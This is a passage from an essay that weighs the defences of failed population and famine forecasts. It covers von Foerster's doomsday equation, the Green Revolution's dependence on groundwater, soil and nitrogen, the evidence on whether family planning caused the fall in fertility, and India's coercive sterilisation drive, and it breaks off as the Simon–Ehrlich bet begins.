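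Other obituary writers described the forecasts differently. Mongabay (2026), an environmental news site, called the famine forecasts "too stark". Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, judged that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population "has not proved to be justified". Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* (2026) left the question open with "premature or wrong". The Associated Press headed its account "A matter of when", according to Palo Alto Daily Post's *Stanford Professor known for the book ‘The Population Bomb’ dead at 93*, and reported supporters' reply that the Green Revolution might only have forestalled famine. The dispute was still going on in December, when Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, attacked a leading scientific journal's tribute for calling Ehrlich a "visionary".

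### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Ehrlich's later forecasts were vague, but one from 1960 gave an exact date. In *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

In the simplest model of population, the growth rate is constant, and the population doubles at fixed intervals. Biologists usually assume that the rate falls as animals crowd together and compete for food, so that numbers level off, as they do among fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues at the University of Illinois assumed the opposite for humans. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect itself better from hazards and grow faster. If N is the population and *a* its growth rate, then *a* = *a*₀N^(1/k), where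 *a*₀ and k are constants to find from the data. Solving for N gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k,

where t is the year, K is another constant, and t₀ is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The authors called t₀ "doomsday". They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

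The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent. Because k is so close to 1, the population on the curve doubles in about half the time left until doomsday. That doubling time was about 33 years in 1960 and 5 years by 2016.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual, UN estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
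| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula matched world population well for more than thirty years, and if anything its predictions were too low. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was still above the predicted level. By then, though, the growth rate had fallen from its 1960s peak as couples had fewer children. Under the formula, it should have kept rising, to almost 4 percent a year by 2000 and 14 percent by 2020. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, likewise finds that the formula was right only until the 1990s. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, reports that many demographers now worry about falling births instead.

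The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. Von Foerster's paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way, so a defender could say that doomsday might still come as late as 2032. But even with that later date, the formula would have put about 25 billion people on Earth in 2025, three times the real number. The formula gave a figure for every year, so anyone with a population table could see by about 2005 that it had broken down, whereas a claim that famine will come some day can't be checked this way.

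Von Foerster and his colleagues also need less defending than Ehrlich. They made a conditional forecast, and the condition, printed under the title, did not hold. They proposed a way to keep it from holding, by bringing the average family down to just over two children, which is roughly where the world average is now. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that the paper was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster never believed in a doomsday in 2026. The text supports him, since von Foerster and his colleagues remark that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years and that their formula puts Adam 200 billion years ago. They did commit themselves on food, concluding with "considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations, and so far they have been right.

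### Dangers that do arrive late

The timing defence is sometimes sound. In 1985 the US Geological Survey endorsed a prediction, made with 95 percent confidence, that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike Parkfield, California, by early 1993. The next such earthquake there, of magnitude 6.0, did not strike until September 2004. Anyone who had concluded in 1993 that the fault was harmless would have been mistaken, but the seismologists were still wrong about how regularly the fault slips.

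Ehrlich expected climate change to become a serious threat later than it did. He told Climate One that he had thought it would be a big problem around 2100, and that it already was one. His date was off by several decades, but the danger was real. Pelley told viewers in 2023 that Ehrlich had been wrong about famine, but that he had also written in 1968 that heat from greenhouse gases would melt polar ice. Ehrlich deserves less credit for this than it might seem, because he also recalled that scientists in 1968 were still debating whether pollution would mostly cool the planet or warm it.

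Continued worry was justified in both cases because something measurable kept building after the forecast. The plates on either side of the San Andreas fault kept moving after 1993, and the carbon dioxide in the air has risen every year since 1968. There was also a measurable warning among the reindeer on St Matthew Island. Their average adult body weight fell by about 40 percent between 1957 and 1963, so a biologist who weighed them could have seen the famine coming while the herd was still growing.

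A forecaster can also help outsiders tell a delayed danger from a mistaken prediction by keeping the event the same, saying which assumptions failed, and setting a new date based on the corrected ones. Ehrlich did part of this in 2018, when he admitted misjudging how fast the new farming would spread. But he did not use that correction to set a new date for the famines, and the collapse he forecast instead was a different event.

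The amount of food per person, the measure closest to Ehrlich's original argument about famine, rose after 1968. His defenders reply that this is the wrong measure, because farmers raised their harvests by depleting soil, groundwater and fossil fuels.

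## The Green Revolution as borrowed time

Borlaug (1970), who bred the short-stemmed wheats, warned early on that the gains might not last. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, he said that the new harvests had given humanity "a breathing space". He said there would be enough food for three decades if governments spread the methods fully, but that the success would be "ephemeral only" unless people also had fewer children.

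Borlaug shared much of the forecasters' outlook. He thought Malthus had been right to raise the alarm, he wrote of a "Population Monster", and he recalled that famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago". He was also modest about the new varieties, which so far had helped only wheat, rice and maize, mostly on irrigated land.

Borlaug disagreed with Ehrlich and the Paddocks, whose triage would have stopped food aid to India. He wanted international granaries stocked before famine struck, and thought that people who let future famines happen would be guilty of "criminal negligence". He was confident that people would bring population growth under control within two decades. In his *Acceptance Speech* (1970), he told campaigners for more food and campaigners for fewer births that together they could win "a decisive and lasting victory". He forecast trouble after about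 2000 if births did not fall.

In their 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs were less hopeful and called the Green Revolution a "medium-term success". The argument behind that phrase has three claims: farmers got the extra food by running down stocks of groundwater, soil, crop diversity and fossil fuel; these stocks will fail before substitutes arrive; and the population will keep growing until the stocks fail. If all three are true, the Green Revolution made the eventual famine worse, because more people will be alive to suffer it.

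### Catton's phantom carrying capacity

William Catton, an American sociologist, worked out the theory in his book *Overshoot* (1980). He defined carrying capacity as the "maximum persistently feasible load" that an environment can bear (quoted in Montague's 2009 review of the book, also titled *Overshoot*). People can raise it by taking land from other people or other species, which Catton called takeover. They can also exceed it temporarily by using up a stock of resources, which he called drawdown. Phantom carrying capacity was his term for the share of a population that depends on drawdown and could not be supported permanently once the stock ran out.

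Resilience's *Dependence on Phantom Carrying Capacity* (2005) reprints the chapter in which Catton quantified this. In 1970 the average American used energy equal to 58 barrels of oil a year. An acre of maize, turned into alcohol, would yield almost 3 barrels after subtracting the fuel needed to farm it. Each American would therefore need about 20 acres of fuel crops, but the country had only about 5 acres of farmland per person. Catton concluded that without fossil fuel the United States could support at most 51 million people living as they did in 1970, a quarter of its actual population. He estimated that for the whole world, living on each year's plant growth would take the equivalent of ten earths.

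Catton's arithmetic is sound, but he assumes that people who run out of oil must grow their fuel. An American solar farm now produces around 400 megawatt-hours per acre each year, nearly 80 times the energy in three barrels of oil. A quarter of an acre of panels would therefore replace his 20 acres of maize, leaving aside the cost of storing the power. Catton also cites a figure that only about 30 percent of the country's fuel went into growing food and getting it to the table, so a shortage would have made Americans much poorer before it starved them.

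His point about dependence on fossil fuels still holds, since they still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. He also saw that modern farming looks efficient only if you ignore the fuel. A rice grower in Arkansas worked less than two days on an acre, while a Japanese grower with a hoe worked ninety to get the same crop. But the Arkansas grower also used fuel, power and fertiliser equal in energy to 800 days of human work.

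### Scarcity as a cause of invention

In *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965), the Danish economist Ester Boserup had already argued that the number of people determines how they farm, whereas Malthus held that the food supply determines how many people can live. In a thinly settled forest, families burn a clearing, plant it for a year or two and leave it fallow for twenty. As their numbers grow, they shorten the fallow until they plant every year or even twice a year, and to keep the soil fertile they have to manure, weed, plough and irrigate. Each step gets more food from a hectare but usually takes more work per sack of grain, so farmers put it off until they need the food, and a low yield may mean only that they have not yet needed a higher one.

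The American economist Julian Simon extended this to all resources in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). A shortage raises the price, so people can profit by finding more of the resource, using less of it or inventing a substitute. Simon thought people usually ended up better off than if the shortage had never happened. The agricultural economists Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan found a similar pattern in the history of farming. Japan, where land was scarce, bred crops that responded to fertiliser, while the United States, where labour was scarce, built machines. MIT Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) describes the same response to a scarcity of young workers since 1950, in which companies adopted labour-saving technology and output per worker rose.

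In all these cases, the people who could reduce the scarcity were also hurt by it, through wages, land prices or hours of work. Where users do not pay for what they use up, nothing triggers Simon's mechanism.

### India's falling water table

Groundwater in north-west India is such a case. Borlaug reported that Indian farmers had sunk 70,000 private tube-wells in the 1969–70 season alone, and the country now has around 20 million wells. Rain refills the aquifers, so pumping depletes them only when farmers take more than the rain puts back, and in Punjab they take far more. Kamal Vatta of Punjab Agricultural University told NDTV that, in the government's 2025 assessment, the state pumped 26.3 cubic kilometres of groundwater, or 156 percent of the 16.8 it could safely extract.

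Satellites can detect the groundwater loss because an aquifer's gravitational pull weakens slightly as it empties. *Summer Monsoon Drying Accelerates India's Groundwater Depletion Under Climate Change* combines satellite data with an irrigation model and estimates that north India had a net loss of 450 cubic kilometres between 2002 and 2021. It attributes part of this to weaker monsoons and warmer winters. Down To Earth reports a study with a much lower figure, 64.6 cubic kilometres over roughly the same period, for hotspots in the north and north-west. The studies cover different areas, but the gap is wide enough that both figures are best treated as approximate.

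The loss also seems to be speeding up. According to Byrd Center's *Study Highlights Decline in Water Storage in the Indus Basin*, the basin, which includes Punjab, lost 0.65 centimetres of water a year before 2015 and 2.16 centimetres a year afterwards. In a study covered by ThePrint's *North India major groundwater depletion hotspot*, researchers found that more rain won't fully restore what farmers have pumped out. They also found that 95 percent of India's groundwater depletion was in the north. The Tribune reports from the same study that groundwater has recently risen in the south.

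SANDRP (2026), an Indian group that monitors rivers and dams, blames the overuse of groundwater in the north-west largely on water-intensive crops and subsidised electricity. Punjab's farmers pay nothing for the power that runs their pumps, and the government buys their rice at a guaranteed price. They have little reason to save water until their wells fail, and by then their neighbours' wells are failing too. So Boserup and Simon's reply is weak here, but the forecasters' case is not much stronger, because the remedy does not require an invention. The state could charge for power or pay farmers to plant maize or pulses instead of rice, though politicians have found both very hard to do.

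Meha Jain and colleagues estimated in 2021 that if Indian farmers lost all access to the groundwater they are overdrawing, the area they crop in winter could shrink by up to 20 percent nationwide and by 68 percent in the worst-hit districts. Replacing the wells with canals would cut the national loss to 7 percent. Losses on this scale would be a disaster for Punjab and serious for India as a whole, but India now exports about 20 million tonnes of rice a year, more than Punjab grows.

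### Soil, seeds and nitrogen

Soil is running out more slowly. Daniel Evans and colleagues (2020) compared erosion with soil formation at sites around the world and found that more than 90 percent of the conventionally farmed soils were getting thinner. At the measured rates, 16 percent would lose their top 30 centimetres within a century. This supports the claim that farmers are depleting a stock, but most of these soils would take more than a century to lose that much. Farmers also already know how to slow the loss with cover crops, terraces and less ploughing.

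The fear about crop diversity goes back to William Paddock, who expected disease to sweep through fields planted with a few new varieties. Borlaug took the danger seriously, pointing to the leaf blight that destroyed about 15 percent of the American maize crop that summer. But he insisted that the Mexican wheats resisted more diseases than the Indian ones they replaced, and that India was already breeding new types with different resistance. American seed companies replaced the vulnerable maize within about two years. The protection lasts only as long as breeders keep working, so the new varieties created a need for constant breeding more than they delayed an inevitable failure.

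Dependence on synthetic nitrogen is the part of the argument that affects the most people. Borlaug called fertiliser the fuel of the Green Revolution. He said the old tall wheats gave 10 extra kilos of grain for each kilo of nitrogen, and the new ones gave 20 to 25. Factories make the fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, which they get mostly from natural gas and coal. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that synthetic nitrogen fertiliser fed 48 percent of humanity. The same share today would be about 4 billion people.

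India used 1.2 million tonnes of nitrogen in 1969–70 and uses about 20 million now, but its grain harvest has grown only about three and a half times. Even allowing for the nitrogen that goes to other crops, an extra kilo produces much less grain than it used to.

The air will not run out of nitrogen, so the possible limit on fertiliser is the supply of fossil fuel, which has a substitute. From the late 1920s, Norwegian factories made fertiliser with hydrogen that they split from water using hydroelectric power. This hydrogen costs more than hydrogen from gas, often about twice as much. The extra cost would hurt poor farmers badly, but fertiliser would still be available. Borlaug hoped for a free source of nitrogen and described a dream in which scientists in 1990 bred bacteria that supplied it to cereals, but farmers still buy most of their nitrogen.

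Crops also need phosphorus, which has no substitute. In 2009 some researchers expected production of phosphate rock to peak around 2033. Two years later the US Geological Survey raised its estimate of world reserves from 16 billion tonnes to 65 billion, mainly because of new figures for Morocco. At today's rate of mining, those reserves would last about 300 years.

### Yields since 1990

Cereal yields kept rising after 1990, though they should have levelled off if the stocks were already failing. By FAO's figures, the world average rose from about 2.8 tonnes per hectare in 1990 to about 4.2 in the early 2020s, and India's wheat yield rose from about 2.2 tonnes to 3.5. In percentage terms, growth in the world average has slowed from about 2.5 percent a year between 1961 and 1990 to 1.3 percent since, but population growth has slowed by about as much.

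The averages include places where yields are not rising. Deepak Ray and colleagues (2012) mapped harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans and found that yields had never improved, had stopped rising or had collapsed on 24 to 39 percent of the land, depending on the crop. Farmers elsewhere have so far made up the difference.

Rising yields do not prove that substitutes will always arrive in time. An aquifer can support a full harvest until shortly before the pumps run dry. Simon's account also largely leaves out how long invention takes. The wheat that India harvested in 1968 came from a research programme that the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government had begun in 1943, when Mexico was importing more than half its wheat. Scarcity did prompt that programme, as Boserup would expect, but the scarcity was in Mexico rather than India. If the breeders had started only when India's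 rains failed in 1965, and had taken as long, the seed would have been ready in the late 1980s. Borlaug thought that a country without scientists would need 18 to 25 years just to train enough of them.

### When the population will stop growing

The claim that population will keep growing until the stocks fail has held up worst. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the current edition, projects a rise from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN's demographers estimate an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, one fewer than in 1990, and most of the growth up to 2054 will come from the large number of young people already alive.

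The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak much sooner, in 2056, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). The Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) gives their peak as 9 billion. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), the economists judge that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, the rate at which each generation just replaces itself, and they see no country where the decline is levelling off.

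Even under the UN's higher population projection, feeding everyone as well as today would take about 26 percent more food over some 60 years, or less than 0.4 percent more each year. Richer diets will add to that, but farmers have been raising cereal yields more than three times as fast. In 1968, they had to produce 2 percent more each year just to keep food per person constant.

A population that has stopped growing can still empty an aquifer. Lower birth rates make it easier to restore depleted groundwater, but they do not replace any of the water already used.

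### What would count as repayment

An argument about debt ought to come with some way of telling when the borrower has paid it off, or has defaulted. For the main stocks, observers could look for these signs:

| Stock | Sign of repayment | Sign of default |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater in north-west India | Water tables hold steady for a decade and harvests do not fall | Wells fail, farmers abandon irrigated land, and harvests elsewhere do not make up the loss |
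| Soil | Fields lose soil no faster than it forms | Yields fall on eroded land even with more fertiliser |
| Nitrogen | Most fertiliser comes from factories that use no fossil fuel, at a price poor farmers can pay | Farmers cut back because fuel is scarce, and food per person falls for years |

By these signs India's groundwater debt is still growing, and the world has barely begun to repay the one for nitrogen.

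Catton came close to naming a test, since his argument implies that people will be safe once they live on current energy income. But he measured that income in crops and set no date for his prediction, so further decades of plenty would not count against it. The Ehrlichs' *The Population Explosion* (1990) implies a similar test, also without a date. It calls a place overpopulated if its people cannot live there without rapidly depleting nonrenewable resources or degrading the environment that supports them.

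Borlaug did give a date for the end of the breathing space, and he returned to Oslo when it came. In *The Green Revolution Revisited and the Road Ahead*, Borlaug (2000) named poverty as the main obstacle to distributing food fairly and said that rapid population growth made it worse. But he no longer thought the breathing space was about to end. He said the world had, or would soon have, the technology to feed 10 billion people sustainably, and he was more worried about whether farmers would be allowed to use it.

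## Did the alarm cause the fall in birth rates?

Couples also began having fewer children than the forecasters had assumed, which suggests another defence. If the alarm caused the fall in births, the forecasters could argue that their warnings helped prevent what they had predicted.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses because depositors hear a rumour that it is collapsing and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote he called the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes people's behaviour so much that it does not come true. Most writers now call this a self-defeating prophecy. It can happen only where people can react to a forecast, and Merton pointed out that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit.

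A failed famine warning is hard to judge because the forecaster is right if famine comes and can say that people listened if it doesn't. To tell whether a warning worked or was simply mistaken, you need to know what would have happened without it, and we can't observe how the 1970s would have gone without Paul Ehrlich's warnings.

Sometimes there is still enough evidence to credit a warning with preventing the harm it predicted. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, factories all but stopped making them, and the amount in the air has since fallen. Chemists know roughly how much ozone the gases would have destroyed if they had been released, so the warning's effect is easy to trace.

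Ehrlich has an extra difficulty with this defence, because he had said that nothing could prevent a rise in the world death rate. If people prevented it by acting on his warning, that claim was still wrong. The defence suits forecasters such as C. P. Snow and Heinz von Foerster better, since they said what people could do to avoid disaster.

### Who claimed credit

The forecasters and their allies have mostly claimed little credit for the fall in birth rates. In their 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs called the aim of *The Population Bomb* "partially achieved". They asked how much the book had reduced births in the United States, but did not claim to know.

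The alarm can explain at most a modest share of the fall in American birth rates, because roughly two-thirds of the fall came before *The Population Bomb* went on sale in May 1968. American women were having about 3.7 children each in 1957, at the height of the baby boom, just under 2.5 in 1968 and about 1.7 by 1976. Nearly all the babies born in 1968 were conceived before the book came out. The decline after 1968 coincided with wider use of the pill, later marriage and legal abortion. In any case, the United States had surplus grain, and nobody expected the great famines to start there.

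Ehrlich also co-founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth, now called Population Connection, in 1968. In *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*, Nater (2026) credited him with a major role in launching the population movement and said the book had raised awareness of neglected issues, but did not say that it had lowered birth rates. The Overpopulation Project's *Goodbye Paul Ehrlich* likewise says that the book "powerfully shaped public discussion". The philosopher Philip Cafaro commented under that tribute that the gloomy forecasts of starvation had helped to draw attention to population, though Ehrlich lost some credibility when they did not come true on schedule.

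Although Dorling is a critic, he credits the book with more influence than these admirers do. He writes that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged mass sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China and, more happily, helped to spread contraception and abortion rights around the world.

For the warning to have prevented famine, it must have done more than raise awareness. It must have led governments or couples to act, their action must have lowered birth rates, and the lower birth rates must have made the difference between enough food and too little.

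### Family planning before 1968

Alarm about population growth led to policies, but much of that alarm predated Ehrlich's book. In *Population-Control Policies and Fertility Convergence* (2017), De Silva and Tenreyro trace what they call a global population-control programme to the fear of a population explosion after the Second World War. India began the first national programme in 1952. In the same year, John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council, which supplied research and technical help to such programmes. In 1959, a presidential committee on American military aid recommended that the government help countries deal with rapid population growth if they asked. Sweden funded family planning in Ceylon, India and Pakistan from 1962.

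The US aid agency spent a total of about $10 million on population programmes in the fiscal years 1965 to 1967. Late in 1967, Congress set aside $35 million for the fiscal year ending in June 1968. *The Population Bomb* came out in the last weeks of that fiscal year, so Ehrlich's book and television appearances cannot explain this first increase. They may well have made it easier for politicians to vote for the later ones, which raised the agency's spending to more than $120 million a year by 1972.

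Many governments acted later still. De Silva and Tenreyro see a 1974 UN population conference in Bucharest as a turning point. They count 40 governments with an explicit policy of lowering fertility in 1976 and 82 in 1996. By then the famine forecasts had plainly failed, so it is hard to believe that fear of imminent starvation moved the latecomers.

A defender can fairly say that Ehrlich was part of a larger neo-Malthusian movement that got population policies adopted. But Ehrlich then shares the credit with Rockefeller, Swedish aid officials and India's own planners, most of whom had started work before he was famous and without predicting hundreds of millions of deaths in the 1970s.

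### When fertility fell

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if current birth rates by age lasted through her life. Lam (2021), in *Reduced fertility from better access to contraception may not improve women’s health*, gives UN estimates of it for nine large countries, including these seven:

| Country | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
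| Bangladesh | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Brazil | 6.1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| China | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| India | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 5.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Mexico | 6.8 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Thailand | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Most of these declines became substantial in the 1970s, which is consistent with the defence. But they did not closely follow policy. India had had a national family planning programme for eighteen years by 1970, yet its fertility fell by only 0.3 births per woman between 1960 and 1970. Brazil's fell by more than one birth per woman in the same decade and kept falling in the 1970s under a military regime that opposed birth control, while a private charity ran the main family planning effort.

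China's decline was the fastest, and most of it came before the one-child policy of 1979. From 1973 the government pressed couples to marry late, wait between births and stop at two or three children. China was largely closed to Western books in those years, so *The Population Bomb* is very unlikely to have caused the decline.

### Contraceptives or smaller desired families?

Economists and demographers have argued for decades about whether family planning programmes lower fertility much. The sharpest attack came from Lant Pritchett's 1994 World Bank paper, *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*. He compared each country's actual fertility rate with the rate it would have had if women had borne no more children than they told interviewers they wanted. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in actual fertility between countries.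 In countries where women wanted one more child, they had roughly one more. The desired rate in Cameroon in 1978 was 6.1 and the actual rate 6.4, while in Sri Lanka in 1987 the desired rate was 2.2 and the actual rate 2.6.

Women's answers about how many children they want may reflect the family they already have, since a mother may not like to say that she never wanted her fifth child. Pritchett checked this by using a question about the future, whether women wanted another child, and got nearly the same result. In 17 countries surveyed twice, several years apart, actual fertility fell by an average of 1.08 births and desired fertility by 1.32. If better access to contraceptives had driven the decline, unwanted births should have fallen, but they rose in 11 of the 17 countries. He concluded that the supply of contraception explained at most 5 percent of the differences in fertility between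 countries, and that governments wanting fewer births should improve women's schooling, health and incomes.

Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, replied to Pritchett within months. They agreed that social and economic change mattered a great deal, but not that the programmes had only a small effect. Thirty years later, the demographer John Bongaarts (2024), in *Fertility transitions in the Global South*, objected that Pritchett had drawn conclusions about change over time mainly from comparing countries at one time. Studies that follow countries over time attribute between 53 and 74 percent of the fall in fertility to women wanting fewer children, and the remaining 26 to 47 percent to women getting better at avoiding births they did not want.

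Bongaarts is equally critical of the opposite extreme. A 2022 study by Mobolaji Ibitoye, John Casterline and Chenyao Zhang attributed less than 10 percent of the rise in modern contraceptive use to changing preferences, but he points out that wanting a small family itself leads people to use contraception. A woman who wants two children and has them by 25 must then avoid pregnancy for about twenty years, which gives her a strong reason to find a method that works.

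The campaigners also tried to change how many children people wanted, which gives anyone who wants to credit the alarm another answer to Pritchett. According to De Silva and Tenreyro, programmes that only handed out contraceptives in the 1950s and 1960s often failed, and governments then turned to persuasion. India painted "A small family is a happy family" on walls, and South Korea told parents to "Stop at two, regardless of sex". In surveys from 52 countries, a fall in the ideal number of children accounted for 58 percent of the fall in fertility. If the slogans caused much of the fall in the ideal number, Pritchett could be wrong about the programmes even if he is right about contraceptives.

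De Silva and Tenreyro find that fertility fell further between 1960 and 2013 in countries that spent more on family planning or ran stronger programmes, even after accounting for changes in income, schooling, urban growth and infant deaths. They acknowledge that they cannot establish causation. A government that runs good clinics may also do other things that make parents want fewer children, and leaders may find it easier to promote small families once citizens have begun to want them.

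Schooling is a strong rival explanation. Bongaarts and Hodgson (2022), in *Fertility Transition in the Developing World*, followed developing countries from 1960 to 2015 and found that each extra year of schooling for women was associated with about 0.42 fewer births. Child deaths mattered less, and income and urban growth had no clear effect of their own. They still think social and economic change explains only part of the decline, and that family planning programmes and people copying their neighbours may also have contributed.

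### The Matlab experiment

The best evidence that a programme can lower births comes from Matlab, a poor rural district of Bangladesh where cholera researchers already kept a register of every birth and death. According to *Bugs in the Bed*, the country had recently gone through a catastrophic storm, a war and a famine, and some commentators believed that family planning could not succeed in such a place.

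In October 1977 the researchers began an intensive service in half of the district's villages. Every two weeks a trained, educated local woman visited each married woman of childbearing age and offered her pills, condoms, injections or an intrauterine device. The other half had only the ordinary government service. Within 18 months the share of women using contraception in the first group rose from 7 to 33 percent. By 1980 the total fertility rate was 5.1 in the first group and 6.7 in the second.

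The researchers did not assign villages at random, but Lam notes that the two areas looked very similar at the start. He also reports a later study that found women in the programme area ended up with 0.5 to 0.7 fewer births, well below the early gap of 1.6. The later figure is probably lower partly because many women used contraception to space their children. A postponed birth lowers this year's fertility rate, even if the child arrives later.

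The visitors also brought medical care for mothers and children. *Health Transitions and the Rise of Modern Contraceptive Prevalence* argues that accounts of Matlab often neglect this care, although the original researchers thought it was an important part of the success. Because Matlab tested contraceptives and medical care together, nobody can say exactly how much of the effect came from contraceptives alone.

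Pritchett accepted that the programme had lowered fertility but thought it too expensive to copy. By the time he wrote, a woman of 35 would have had more than 300 visits. The basic service for each woman of childbearing age cost about 5 percent of Bangladesh's income per head. That was about 35 times what Asian governments typically spent on comparable services. Preventing one birth cost $180, more than an average Bangladeshi's yearly income.

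His argument implies that ordinary programmes probably had only a limited effect, but it does not show that they had none. On this evidence, family planning probably sped up the fall in births in many countries, though researchers still disagree about how much.

### Why the 1970s were too soon

Suppose, generously, that the alarm did slow population growth at once. If the 3.5 billion people of 1968 had gone on increasing by 2.0 percent a year for ten years, the total would have reached

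3.5 × 1.020¹⁰ ≈ 4.27 billion,

and at 1.8 percent it would have reached

3.5 × 1.018¹⁰ ≈ 4.18 billion.

The difference is about 83 million people, or 2 percent. All of them would have been children under ten, who eat roughly half as much as adults, so the world would have needed only about 1 percent less food. The world's grain harvest grew by around 30 percent during the 1970s. Needing 1 percent less food might have helped in a bad year, but it cannot have determined whether hundreds of millions of people starved.

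A larger fall in growth does not rescue the argument:

| Yearly growth from 1968 | Population after 10 years | Population after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 4.27 billion | 9.4 billion |
| 1.8% | 4.18 billion (2% fewer) | 8.5 billion (9% fewer) |
| 1.5% | 4.06 billion (5% fewer) | 7.4 billion (22% fewer) |

After its 1974 famine, Bangladesh got through the rest of the decade without another on that scale. Falling births contributed almost nothing to this, since the fertility rate was still 6.8 births per woman in 1975 and 6.4 in 1980.

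Over fifty years the effect is much larger because the yearly differences compound. Fewer girls born in 1970 meant fewer mothers in the 1990s, and fewer again today. At a steady 2 percent growth rate, the world would have had 9.4 billion people in 2018 instead of about 7.7 billion. If the population movement was responsible for even a tenth of that gap, there were 170 million fewer people to feed. Its supporters can reasonably argue that this eased the pressure on land and water today, but it came too late to explain why the famines predicted for the 1970s did not happen.

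### Credit and coercion

Anyone who takes credit for the population policies must also accept responsibility for what governments did under them. India's worst year ended in March 1977, during the Emergency, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had suspended civil liberties. Officials had sterilisation quotas to fill, and some withheld pay, licences or housing from people who refused. In some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about 8.3 million people that year, three times as many as the year before, and about three-quarters of them were men. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people.

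The campaign did not visibly speed up the fall in India's fertility rate. In Lam's table, the rate fell by 0.4 births between 1970 and 1975 and by the same amount between 1975 and 1980. Gandhi lost the election in March 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell below one million the following year.

Ehrlich did not design this campaign. For years, India had been paying people to be sterilised, and an Indian minister had proposed compulsory sterilisation for fathers of three or more children before *The Population Bomb* appeared. The evidence that limits Ehrlich's share of the credit also limits his share of the blame, and Dorling gives no detail on how the book influenced Indian policy. But Ehrlich had backed the minister's proposal in his book, writing "Coercion? Perhaps, but coercion in a good cause," and he is responsible for that advice whether or not the Indian government followed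 it.

According to Nater, he replied that he had warned of horrors to prevent them, and that people who acted early and voluntarily could avoid harsher measures later. Population Connection no longer defends everything in the book. Nater (2026), in *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich's legacy*, calls the book "problematic" for suggesting that coercion might be necessary if voluntary methods failed. She also quotes Ehrlich's 2018 admission that it "needed more on women's rights". Dorling writes that Ehrlich never expressed regret over the policies in India and China.

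A defender might credit the alarm with only the voluntary programmes. Thailand's fertility rate fell from 5.6 to 2.1 in twenty years without anything like India's Emergency, which is a strong argument that coercion was unnecessary. But it also undermines Ehrlich's 1968 argument that voluntary family planning would not be enough.

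## The 1980 bet with Julian Simon on metal prices

In 1980 Julian Simon, an economist who thought that shortages prompt people to invent solutions, offered Ehrlich a bet on the price of raw materials on an agreed future date. Anyone could check the result, whereas nobody can test whether the warning in Ehrlich's book changed what happened in the 1970s. Ehrlich took the bet and lost, and he and his allies then had another failed forecast to explain.

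### Why Simon trusted prices

Simon measured the scarcity of copper by what people must give up to get a pound of it. He objected to measuring it by how much is left in the ground because nobody knows that amount, and because people want copper only for what it does, such as carrying electricity or water, which other materials can also do. By this measure, if people have to give up less than before to get a pound, copper has become less scarce for those who use it, even though miners have dug up part of the supply.

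Metal prices also reflect expectations, because mine owners can choose when to sell. Suppose copper sells for $1 a pound and mine owners expect it to sell for $5 in ten years. They could earn about 17 percent a year by leaving it in the ground, so they would sell less now, and the price would rise long before the mines were empty. Owners can misjudge future prices, but they lose money when they do.

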